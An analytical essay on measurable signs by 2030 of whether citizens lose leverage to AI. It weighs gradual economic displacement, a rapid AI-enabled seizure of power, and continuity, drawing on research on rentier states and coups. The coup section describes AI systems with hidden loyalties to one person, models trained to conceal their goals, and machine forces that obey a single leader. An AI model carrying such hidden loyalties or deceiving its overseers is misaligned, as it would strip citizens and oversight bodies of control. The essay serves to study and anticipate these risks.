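# Signs to 2030 that would show how citizens are losing leverage to AI, if they are

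## What gives citizens leverage, and when a sign tells two accounts apart

Citizen leverage is the ability of ordinary people to win concessions from employers and rulers who need something from them or fear what they can withhold. Workers can stop working, taxpayers can resist paying, soldiers can refuse to fire, crowds can block a street or a port, and in democracies adults can vote. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether advanced artificial intelligence will weaken this leverage by doing what employers and states now need people to do. They disagree about how that would happen, how fast, and whether it will happen at all. They also make different predictions about wages, tax receipts, armies and strikes, and anyone can check some of those predictions by about 2030.

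Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways people keep economies and governments roughly in line with what they want. People do this explicitly when they vote, boycott or strike. They also do it implicitly, without anyone intending it, because economies and states run on human labor and thought and so have to sustain the people who provide them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind matters more for states, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen it absent.

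### The channels

Work is the most familiar channel. A strike reduces an employer's output for as long as nobody else can do the job, so a union loses leverage once an AI system can do it. Work also gives citizens leverage more slowly. States that had to compete economically needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed rulers to build public schools and extend political rights. Their examples are South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and the rule of law and democracy followed after two generations. This is a very general account of the history, and the evidence for the tax channel is better.

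Taxes give people something to withhold from the state. In the standard account of early modern Europe, wars grew more expensive, land rents and the sale of offices no longer paid for them, and rulers who turned to their subjects for money met resistance until they made concessions. Scholars call this tax bargaining. It is hard to test with historical evidence because rulers did not choose at random whom to tax. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) studies a tax campaign that was randomized. In 2016 a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo sent collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighborhoods of Kananga, a city where almost nobody had ever paid property tax. Compliance rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighborhoods also became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit a written evaluation of the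 government, a 31% increase, although taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income.

People at those meetings often demanded better services in return for future taxes. Some of them had been registered by the collectors but had not paid, which fits bargaining, since they could still withhold the tax. But people who had already paid also took part, which bargaining alone does not explain. Weigel does not claim that Kananga explains Europe, and notes that the scholar Deborah Boucoyannis puts coercion at the center of taxation, where others see a contract. The experiment also measured what citizens asked for, and asking gives them leverage only if the government has to respond. Still, the result makes the opposite case, the rentier state, easier to understand. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource or a few firms, so it seldom has to ask its population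 for money and gives people fewer occasions to ask for anything in return.

Military service worked on a larger scale. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, followed thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before the railroad, an army fed itself largely from the land it crossed, and one numbering in the millions would have starved. Railroads removed that limit. States could then field up to a tenth of their population, and to find so many soldiers they had to recruit from most of society. In the data, armies grow sharply from 1859, the first year in which railways played a major part in combat, and shrink from about 1970, when precision missiles began to do from a distance what massed troops had done. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, leaves no significant break. (The evidence for railroads is stronger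 than the evidence for missiles, as Onorato and colleagues say themselves.)

Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass mobilization led to demands that the rich pay more, to even out the burden of war. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, looked for this effect within Britain, using the home addresses of more than 839,000 British dead of the First World War. Between 1918 and 1935, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote for each extra percentage point in the death rate of a constituency's conscripts. Members of Parliament from the hardest-hit places also voted more often for progressive taxes, especially Conservatives. Tchaouchev acknowledges that war debt probably raised taxes as well, and cites German research linking local war deaths to support for the extreme right. Sacrifice in war therefore seems to have given people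 a claim on the state, but it didn't determine what they demanded.

A ruler can do without a mass army and still depend on enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police officers and officials whose obedience makes force possible. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff the security services, and that those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. The great powers' armies shrank decades ago, but the need for enforcers remained, so the size of an army and the automation of enforcement are different signs.

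The power to obstruct is cruder, because it works even where rulers need nothing from the crowd except for it to disperse. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. On this reading, rulers who saw a neighbor fall chose to give up some power before they could be overthrown too.

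Votes come last here because, on one influential theory, elites granted them because they feared unrest. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) asks why a rich elite would give the vote to poor people who will then tax it, as Britain's did in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In the paper's model, a revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. If a fraction µ of total income Y survives, and the poor make up a share λ of the population, each poor person ends up with µY/λ. In most years µ is zero and revolt is pointless, but with probability q it jumps to a level at which the poor gain by revolting. The elite can promise them money in a dangerous year, but everyone knows it will stop paying when the danger passes. Giving them the vote solves this problem because the poor majority then sets the tax rate itself.

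In the model, frequent danger (a high q) has the odd effect of making promises of money believable, so the elite can buy peace without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the best-developed socialist party of its time, got a welfare state. They posted a correction to the paper in 2018, so the algebra is best read as a clear statement of a mechanism. They also list rival explanations: the elite's values changed, factions within it sought new supporters, or the middle class drove reform. They think all of these contributed, and that fear of revolution mattered most for the poor.

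Acemoglu and Robinson's model makes an assumption that matters a great deal for AI: an elite cannot take the vote back, because excluding people becomes difficult once parties exist. If that holds, the vote can outlast the threat of revolt that produced it, and citizens keep some leverage even when µ is permanently zero. If it doesn't, an elite with no revolt to fear has little reason to let the vote keep any real power.

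There is also some doubt about how much the vote did alone. Acemoglu and Robinson note that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, but that period includes the First World War. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared the effects of war and the vote on inheritance taxes over two centuries. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilization for war raised these taxes, and little evidence that wider suffrage did. The study covers only one kind of tax, but it suggests that some of the leverage credited to the vote came from the state's need for people in war.

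### The accounts and the arithmetic

On the displacement account, citizens lose leverage over years as AI replaces them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. On the seizure account, a small group takes power quickly, using AI to replace the people whose cooperation it would once have needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator whose automated army and police follow every order. On the continuity account, citizens largely keep their leverage, or lose it for reasons that predate AI.

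Observations that fit any one of these accounts are easy to find, but they may fit the others just as well. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), gives intelligence analysts a routine for this problem. The analyst draws up a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then judges how much each item helps to tell the hypotheses apart, which the chapter calls its "diagnosticity". The chapter also warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and an analyst who never lists the right answer cannot reach it. The three accounts leave out at least one possibility, that power ends up with AI systems themselves rather than with any group of people.

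A likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic an observation is. It is the probability of the observation under one account divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 means the observation does not help choose between the two.

This example uses invented numbers. Someone starts out 40% confident in displacement, 20% in seizure and 40% in continuity, and then learns that the labor share (the part of income that workers receive as wages and benefits) has fallen. Suppose the probability of a fall is 0.6 under displacement and 0.3 under each of the other two accounts. Multiplying each starting confidence by the matching probability gives 0.24, 0.06 and 0.12, which add up to 0.42. Dividing each product by 0.42 gives the new confidence in each account. The lower rows of the table repeat the calculation for a world in which the share was already falling before AI, so a further fall was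 fairly likely under any account.

| | Displacement | Seizure | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Probability of a fall | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Confidence after the fall | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Probability of a fall, if the share was already falling | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidence after the fall | 44% | 19% | 37% |

The upper and lower rows describe the same observation, but the likelihood ratio between displacement and continuity is 2 in the upper rows and 1.2 in the lower rows. A ratio of 1.2 barely changes anyone's confidence. The absence of a sign is also evidence. On the upper figures, a labor share that held steady would cut confidence in displacement from 40% to about 28%.

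The arithmetic invites double counting. Suppose the government's deficit also widens, and our observer treats that as a fresh sign with the same probabilities. Confidence in displacement jumps from 57% to 73%. But *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how the two are connected: governments tax labor more heavily than capital, so when automation lowers labor's share, the deficit worsens as a result. Much of the second sign was already in the first. (In the same model wages rise while labor's share falls, so workers can grow richer while employers and the treasury come to depend on them relatively less.)

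### Four traps

The most common mistake is to treat a trend that began before AI as evidence of AI's effect, and the lower half of the table shows how much such trends weaken a sign. For example, if the great powers have fewer soldiers in 2030 than in 2020, that continues a decline which Onorato and colleagues date to about 1970, so the continuity account predicts it too. Only a departure from the old trend would do much to distinguish the two accounts, such as a sudden steepening or a fall concentrated in the jobs and units where AI has arrived.

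Some measures lag behind their causes. Steam railways existed for decades before 1859, yet anyone counting soldiers in 1850 would have concluded that the railroad had no military importance. Political effects can take even longer, as the sixty years between Britain's 1867 reform and its 1927 tax level suggest. If a slow measure has not moved by 2030, that should not reassure us, because it probably would not have moved under displacement either.

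Other signs would look much the same whichever account is true, including more capable models, heavier spending on them and, less obviously, unemployment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other groups to forecast the American economy under different speeds of AI progress. Morningstar reports that the median economist put unemployment in 2030 at 5% to 6% in every scenario, because people who give up looking for work or retire early do not count as unemployed. Labor force participation separates the scenarios better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists expected it to drop sharply under exceptionally rapid progress, a scenario they gave a 14% chance. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, not in who holds power, so the numbers do not apply directly to the three accounts, but unemployment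 would be a poor way to tell those apart too.

Some signs would be decisive but would come too late to help. If a government put down a national uprising with machines alone, for example, that would settle much of the argument. Gradual loss may also be noticed too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might escape notice until people have already ceded authority, and suggests tracking them over time to catch the drift earlier. A sign comes too late if the loss can no longer be reversed, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment by the same irreversibility. Watching for earlier steps leaves time to act but weakens the inference, since, as the same paper stresses, evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest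 of it. An army that buys drones has taken one step that the seizure account needs, but most armies that buy drones will never turn them on their own citizens.

### When more than one account is true

Starting figures that add up to 100% imply that only one account can be true, but several could be. Displacement could make a seizure of power easier by reducing the number of people whose refusal would have stopped it. It could also provoke a backlash that restores citizens' leverage. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual accounts for including the feedbacks that make matters worse but omitting those that counteract them, so that in these accounts society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects paths that branch, reverse or jump, and thinks that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause a social rupture before the technology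 arrives.

An observer can handle this by adding the combinations to the table as separate hypotheses, and then the order of events becomes evidence. If labor's share of income and income tax receipts fall for years while governments rely on human police and soldiers as much as they do now, that favors the displacement account, with any seizure still to come. A government that automates its enforcers while it still depends on taxes from wages fits the seizure account better, because it has replaced the people who could refuse its orders while it still needs workers to fund it. If strikes and protests succeed more often as AI spreads, the backlash is real, which supports the continuity account. All of these may have happened somewhere by 2030, and a tally taken only then would not show which came first.

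## The view that citizens lose leverage slowly, as workers and taxpayers stop being needed

In the displacement account, employers cut costs, governments tax whatever makes money, and after some years neither needs most people enough to make concessions to them. This can happen without anyone plotting against ordinary people. Two works from early 2025 supply most of the argument. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) trace how money moves from employers to the treasury. Kulveit and colleagues think states and economies serve people mainly because they run on human work. They extend that idea to culture and are more pessimistic than Drago and Laine.

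### From a hiring freeze to the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine describe a process they call pyramid replacement, which starts in a large white-collar firm. The firm hires graduates every year because senior people leave and junior people move up. Once an AI system can do entry-level work cheaply, managers can save money without firing anyone by hiring fewer graduates. As the systems improve, the hiring cuts reach the next level up. Managers then use a recession or a bad quarter to lay off people they had already stopped needing. In an illustration set in 2030, a system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs, and firms that refuse it lose business to firms that use it. Drago and Laine accept that regulators, unions and skeptical managers could slow the process, and they expect people to keep doing manual work until robots improve.

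Drago and Laine argue that rich investors still have to find talented people, often can't recognize them, and may fail to win them over, which gives people with talent and no money a way to rise. If AI replaces labor, anyone who can pay for the computing power can run as many copies of a first-rate researcher as they like. The returns then go to the owners of capital, and most people lose what Drago and Laine regard as their main source of power, the value of their work. They doubt that politics would correct this, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history that traces the large reductions in inequality of the past to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics.

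Drago and Laine argue that states and other powerful organizations look after people because people bring in revenue and can threaten their hold on power. Schools, courts and roads pay for themselves because they make citizens more productive, so citizens pay more tax. If most revenue comes from AI companies instead, the state gains little by educating people. *The Intelligence Curse* answers a common objection, that parents will always want human teachers for their children. Perhaps they will, but someone has to fund the schools, and the state would have little motive to do so, while parents without wages would lack the money.

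This weakening of the incentive to invest in people is called the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have worse governments than their peers. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, because an oil state still needs people to run the wells and staff the army, and it has to plan for when the oil runs out.

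Voters could tax AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, but a state that did so might fall behind one that put the money into more AI. Drago and Laine don't claim that incentives settle everything, but they think incentives win in the long run because states compete with one another. They give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a few warriors in chariots could dominate a battlefield and a society, but iron was plentiful, so states could arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread out again.

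That step is weaker than the others. If AI makes a country as rich as Drago and Laine think it might, keeping everyone comfortable would cost a small part of its output, which would matter only if competition were very tight. But people living comfortably on a grant would still lack leverage, because they would depend on whoever pays it. Drago and Laine's point about the long-run danger of having no power therefore holds even if the grant is generous.

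### Why losses in one place could spread

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and labor receives about 60% of GDP, so people both produce and choose most of what the economy makes. If AI takes over the work, people earn less, spend less, and have less say over what companies produce. Some of this could happen before the technology is ready. A firm that expects AI to master a skill has little reason to train anyone in it, and a student has little reason to learn it. The resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for AI.

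Drago and Laine mostly leave out culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and practices as spreading from person to person. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the harm it could do. If AI systems come to write, select and even read much of what circulates, an ideology could spread even while the people under its influence do badly. If this is right, it is hard to say what measurable signs to expect by 2030, and for now the argument adds little that could help distinguish between the accounts.

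People who hold this view expect the early stages of the loss of leverage to look like success in government. Crime and petty corruption might fall, tax receipts might rise, and public services might improve, even as citizens find it harder to understand or change government decisions. AI systems that draft and interpret legislation could make the law too complicated for people to follow without AI.

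These systems can check each other, as when voters use the state to protect themselves from the market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems' influence on each other can just as easily do damage. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same. Even if a government supported everyone who lost work to AI, it would gain economic leverage over them, because they would need its payments and it would no longer need their taxes.

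This is a good argument that losses could spread, but it doesn't show that they usually will, because resistance can spread by the same routes. Workers who lose a strike, for example, can vote for a party that changes the law. Jedlička's complaint that gradual accounts leave out such counteracting feedbacks applies here. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that resistance works only while people have some leverage left somewhere, so much depends on how close together the losses come.

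### Whether owners and officials keep control

The two works disagree about who holds power at the end. Drago and Laine expect it to be mostly the owners of capital and the heads of state, who become harder to challenge than ever because money can buy superhuman labor directly. Their best case is a society like Norway but richer, more unequal and more static, where everyone lives well and almost nobody can change their position. In a worse case, those who held capital when AI replaced labor become a permanent aristocracy.

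Kulveit and colleagues think the owners and executives who gain from AI may lose control too. Competition pushes firms to replace their analysts with AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely. It also pushes executives to stop questioning those systems, since checking every decision would put them at a disadvantage. The paper also cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power through a period of very rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy, for example, entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

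Drago and Laine's account partly overlaps with Kulveit and colleagues'. In the last and most speculative stage of Drago and Laine's pyramid, some boards do without human executives, and their worst case is human extinction through a slow drift toward AI power. Still, a board that appoints an AI manager owns the company and can presumably dismiss the manager, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario ownership may eventually give very little control.

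How far executives and officials defer to AI could help show who is right. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. Both numbers could rise on either view, because an owner who hands over decisions and gets exactly what she wanted has not lost control. Cases where the person in charge disagrees with the AI would be more informative. If owners and ministers regularly overrule or replace their systems and suffer little for it, that would support Drago and Laine's view. If they stop overruling them even when the advice goes against their own interests, or if those who do overrule them keep losing out to rivals, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' view.

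The early signs for ordinary citizens are much the same whether or not owners control their AI systems. The difference matters more for remedies, because restricting the owners helps only if they have that control.

### What oil states show

No government has yet relied mainly on AI revenue, so the displacement account uses evidence from countries that rely mainly on oil revenue. Political scientists have disagreed about that evidence for more than twenty years.

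*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) found that, among 113 states between 1971 and 1997, those that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic five years later. This held after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each state already was. On a democracy scale from 0 to 10, oil lowered the score of a state as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by 1.5 points. Other mineral exports had a similar effect but farm exports did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its income does not go to the state.

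Ross also tested how oil might do this. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%, so taxation seems to explain a modest part of it. The effect of taxes faded within two or three years, which suggests that people respond to a new tax quickly or not at all. The result is hard to apply to AI because Ross counts corporate taxes among the taxes that go with democracy, while Drago and Laine expect corporate taxes on AI firms to work like oil money. The study doesn't show whether a government funded by taxes on the profits of a few technology companies would behave like Kuwait's or like an ordinary one.

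There is a bigger problem in a footnote to the paper, which is that oil no longer had a significant effect when Ross compared each country only with itself over time. Countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that the first comparison missed. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection with data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country less democratic. They classed 45 of 53 states that relied on resources as either better off politically or unaffected.

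In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and gave a persuasive reply. For most of those two centuries, countries produced hardly any oil. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profit. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better contracts, and the money began to reach rulers. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, and the effect held even when each country was compared with its own past. Many of the 45 countries that had seemed unharmed did become more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further.

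There is an independent historical reason for the turning point, and Andersen and Ross get the same answer with any break between 1982 and 1990. This reduces the concern that the turning point was chosen after seeing the data to suit the theory. But their reply means that the evidence for the curse comes from about a quarter of a century, and the curse may not hold everywhere even then. Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbors.

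If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did its political damage only once governments collected the money themselves. By the same reasoning, a government that loses income from wage taxes becomes a rentier state only if it can live on revenue from AI profits instead, and those may be hard to tax. The displacement account tends to leave out this condition. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn in *Position* that AI companies can avoid tax by transferring their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A country that loses its payroll taxes and cannot tax the AI companies becomes poor, and its government still has to bargain with whoever is left to tax. The risk of a rentier state is greatest in the few places that host very profitable AI firms or supply their chips.

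### Norway, and democracies that came first

Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It has been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and it had a capable, mostly honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, which treats Norway as a real escape, though one few countries could copy.

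Other evidence also suggests that established democracies are different. Ross's model implies that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. The finding by Andersen and Ross also concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, not democracies that decay.

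Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, tested whether resource windfalls affect democracies and autocracies differently. They used changes in the world price of each country's main export, which most governments can't influence, so politics was unlikely to be causing the windfalls. Windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. They made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic and changed almost nothing in deeply entrenched ones. This is the best evidence against the idea that rich democracies will become like oil states.

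The evidence from oil might not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, a rise in the oil price gives a government extra money without removing its need for people. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's state revenue, but Norwegians still do the country's work, pay taxes on it and staff the police and the army. Second, no established democracy has gone through what the displacement account describes, in which the government gains extra money and also stops needing people.

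The other reason comes from Caselli and Tesei's own explanation of Norway. In their model, people in power decide how much to spend on buying votes, bullying opponents or outright repression, and they spend more when they have more to lose by leaving office. A politician who can expect a good living after a defeat has less reason to resist it. Caselli and Tesei were not writing about AI, but if AI lowered the market value of human talent in general, it would also lower the value of a career after politics, which in their model would make fair elections harder to sustain.

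So an established democracy would probably behave differently, at least for a good while. Institutions that took generations to build are unlikely to give way within four years of a change in the tax base, and the displacement account doesn't depend on their doing so.

### What the account predicts by 2030

Entry-level hiring should weaken first, in the white-collar jobs that AI does best. Labor's share of income should fall next, whether or not it has already begun to. Wages are a less reliable sign. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only near full automation. Good pay rises in 2030 would therefore be compatible with this view. That is a reason not to be reassured by them, but it is also a weakness in the view, because it makes one of the most visible economic numbers nearly useless as a test.

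The tax base should move second. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labor, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how sensitive the taxable labor base is. If ε is 0.5, an invented value, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when labor's share is 60% and about 26% when it is 30%.

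A ceiling that high leaves governments much room to hide the problem. If labor's share of GDP fell from 60% to 50%, a government that collects 15% of GDP from labor could keep the same receipts by raising its average tax rate on labor income from 25% to 30%. Its budget would look healthy, and the tax mix would barely change. It would be better to track both revenue and the tax rates needed to maintain it.

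*The Intelligence Curse* proposes a simpler test, which is whether corporate taxes' share of government revenue starts to approach oil's share in oil-producing countries. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The test is useful, but corporate taxes rise in any boom, so a rise would be weak evidence of the curse unless it came from AI companies and lasted through a downturn. It could also appear in a few places long before it shows in an average, so Korea and California are worth tracking separately.

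Public services and government responsiveness should change last, and they are the hardest signs to interpret. Aging populations and public debt squeeze budgets whether or not citizens are losing leverage. Services can also improve while citizens have no leverage at all. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had the same ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality was still 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute such differences to what rulers must do to stay in power. A credible threat of revolt can produce a welfare state, although Drago and Laine doubt that the threat would remain credible against AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

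A government that is short of money might cut school spending whether or not citizens are losing leverage, so such a cut proves little. It would be much harder to explain without a loss of leverage if the government's revenue from AI were growing fast. The same is true if a government stops giving way to strikes or protests over demands it could easily afford.

The order of these changes also matters. If public services and government responsiveness deteriorate while labor's share of income and the tax base hold steady, AI displacement is probably not the cause, even if everything else fits the account. The exception is education, which governments might cut early because they expect AI to make it pointless, just as Kulveit and colleagues think firms and students will cut back on training. If the account is right, by 2030 labor's share should have clearly fallen and the tax base of the most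 exposed places should have changed somewhat, but established democracies may not treat their citizens any differently. If AI is doing a large part of the economy's paid work by then and labor's share has not moved, that would be strong evidence against the first step of the account.

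## The view that a small group takes power quickly

On this view, citizens can lose their leverage in a sudden seizure of power, even while employers still need their work and the treasury still needs their taxes. The person who takes power could be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for this view. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers. They accept that the systems of early 2025 fell far short of this, but note that many researchers thought it could arrive within five or ten years.

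### Why coups have needed cooperation

Every ruler depends on enforcers, but very few people may actively take part in a coup. Forethought cites the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, which took 60 troops, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which took ten soldiers. Both groups were too small to beat the national army and won because the rest of the army let them. A coup therefore needs the cooperation of thousands of people, even if most of them only stay in their barracks.

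In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why they stay there, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Other writers had treated a coup as a battle, which the more competent side wins, or as a kind of election among officers. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes why Singh rejected both ideas. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They didn't want a civil war, so they joined whichever side they expected to win, and they based that expectation on what they thought everyone else would do.

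Game theorists call this a coordination game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten commanders would back a coup only if they expected at least five of the others to back it. None will join if they all expect the others to stay loyal, and all will join if they expect the others to do so. Either outcome can last, whatever the commanders privately prefer. Now suppose that machines loyal to the plotter replace four of the ten units, and everyone knows it. Each remaining commander needs to expect only one other human to join. If machines replace five units, the remaining commanders will all join, because each already expects five units to back the coup. An army could therefore become much easier to take over long before it was fully automated.

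Expectations can make the stronger side lose. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but his supporters convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight case studies in Singh's book, *Seizing Power*, come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, the officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was behind them, but once it was clear Hitler had survived, nobody believed ordinary soldiers would follow. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.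 The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that one coup in the book collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which suggests the officers acted more from conviction than coordination.

These criticisms can fit with the theory, because soldiers' beliefs affect what they expect of one another. Forethought argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A machine with the wrong instructions would not have that loyalty, or any doubt about whether others would join a coup.

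### The three risk factors

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials facing a hostile power buy robot soldiers in a hurry. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. Nobody needs to be planning a coup for this to happen, and a president can reasonably argue that the armed forces should obey their commander in chief. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says a personal robot army would clearly go against the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident the text forbids one.

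Designing safer military AI is hard. Human operators are responsible for the legality of what today's systems do. A fully autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that an order was legal, and armed forces may not trust a machine to make that judgment. A machine that did nothing in a constitutional crisis would not solve the problem either. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with 10% of the machines if the other 90% stood by, much as sixty soldiers succeeded in Dahomey.

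The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users but secretly favors one person. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company best placed to arrange this, especially once AI systems do most of the company's research and few employees remain to notice. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including systems the company sells to the government. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, although Forethought described such deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

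Davidson has doubts about hidden loyalties as a route to power. A company might plant one successfully and be exposed five years later, when someone ran a better test on a stored copy of the model. Weapons would also depend on hundreds of specialized AI systems, and the armed forces would check the designs, if only because they worry about foreign spies. These are good reasons to think hidden loyalty is less likely by 2030 than open loyalty, which a head of state can demand in public.

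Exclusive access to the strongest AI is dangerous even if no army has bought robots. Forethought expects fewer companies to be able to afford to develop the strongest models, and thinks governments may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Automated research could further widen the leader's advantage. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone would produce as much progress as three recent years. In that case, a company four months ahead would have a lead comparable to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

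Access could also narrow inside a company, as AI replaces researchers and as executives exempt themselves from restrictions that apply to everyone else. But the trend toward fewer developers is far from certain. Forethought acknowledges in a footnote that one dataset of the most expensive models lists four groups before 2020 and more than twenty afterward, and that cheaper methods help developers who are behind catch up.

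The risk factors also make one another worse. Someone with exclusive access to stronger AI could get its advice on how to win approval for military systems loyal to them, or use it to hide a system's loyalty from outsiders whose weaker AI could not detect it.

### A general, a company or a president

Forethought describes several routes to power, some more plausible than others. A military coup could come from a commander whom autonomous weapons obey, from someone who built a hidden loyalty into them, or from someone able to hack many of them at once. All three require the armed forces to have already deployed these weapons widely.

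A private group could avoid that condition by building its own force. Until now this has been slow and conspicuous, because it takes many people and some of them talk. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has attempted a coup, and thinks this is because manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons and no single company supplies all the weapons. AI could remove both obstacles if machines did the fighting and one company's models designed most of the equipment. The company might first dominate ordinary manufacturing, while antitrust cases took years to reach a verdict. This route requires AI to take over physical production as well as research, which makes it the least likely of the three by 2030.

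An elected leader can start with much less and carry out what scholars call an executive coup, filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and removing checks one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could help such a leader plan political strategy, watch opponents and replace officials who might refuse instructions, including those who run elections. The leader would act openly and claim legal authority, so there would be no secret to expose. Davidson considers established democracies much less secure against this than against a military coup, and thinks that rulers in countries such as China and Russia are already at least halfway there.

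### Slow concentration

An executive coup can take years, and when it does, the seizure account begins to resemble the displacement account. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar has since argued that the two belong together. She describes three forces that strengthen one another. Some people seize control of institutions, some become rich enough to get around them, and the public becomes less able to understand what is happening and organize against it. In the article's main scenario, an AI company obtains three of the nine seats on a council that runs American AI development and also supplies the council's advisory systems. By 2035, the executives of that company and one other could take over the council by force but do not need to, because it already does what they want.

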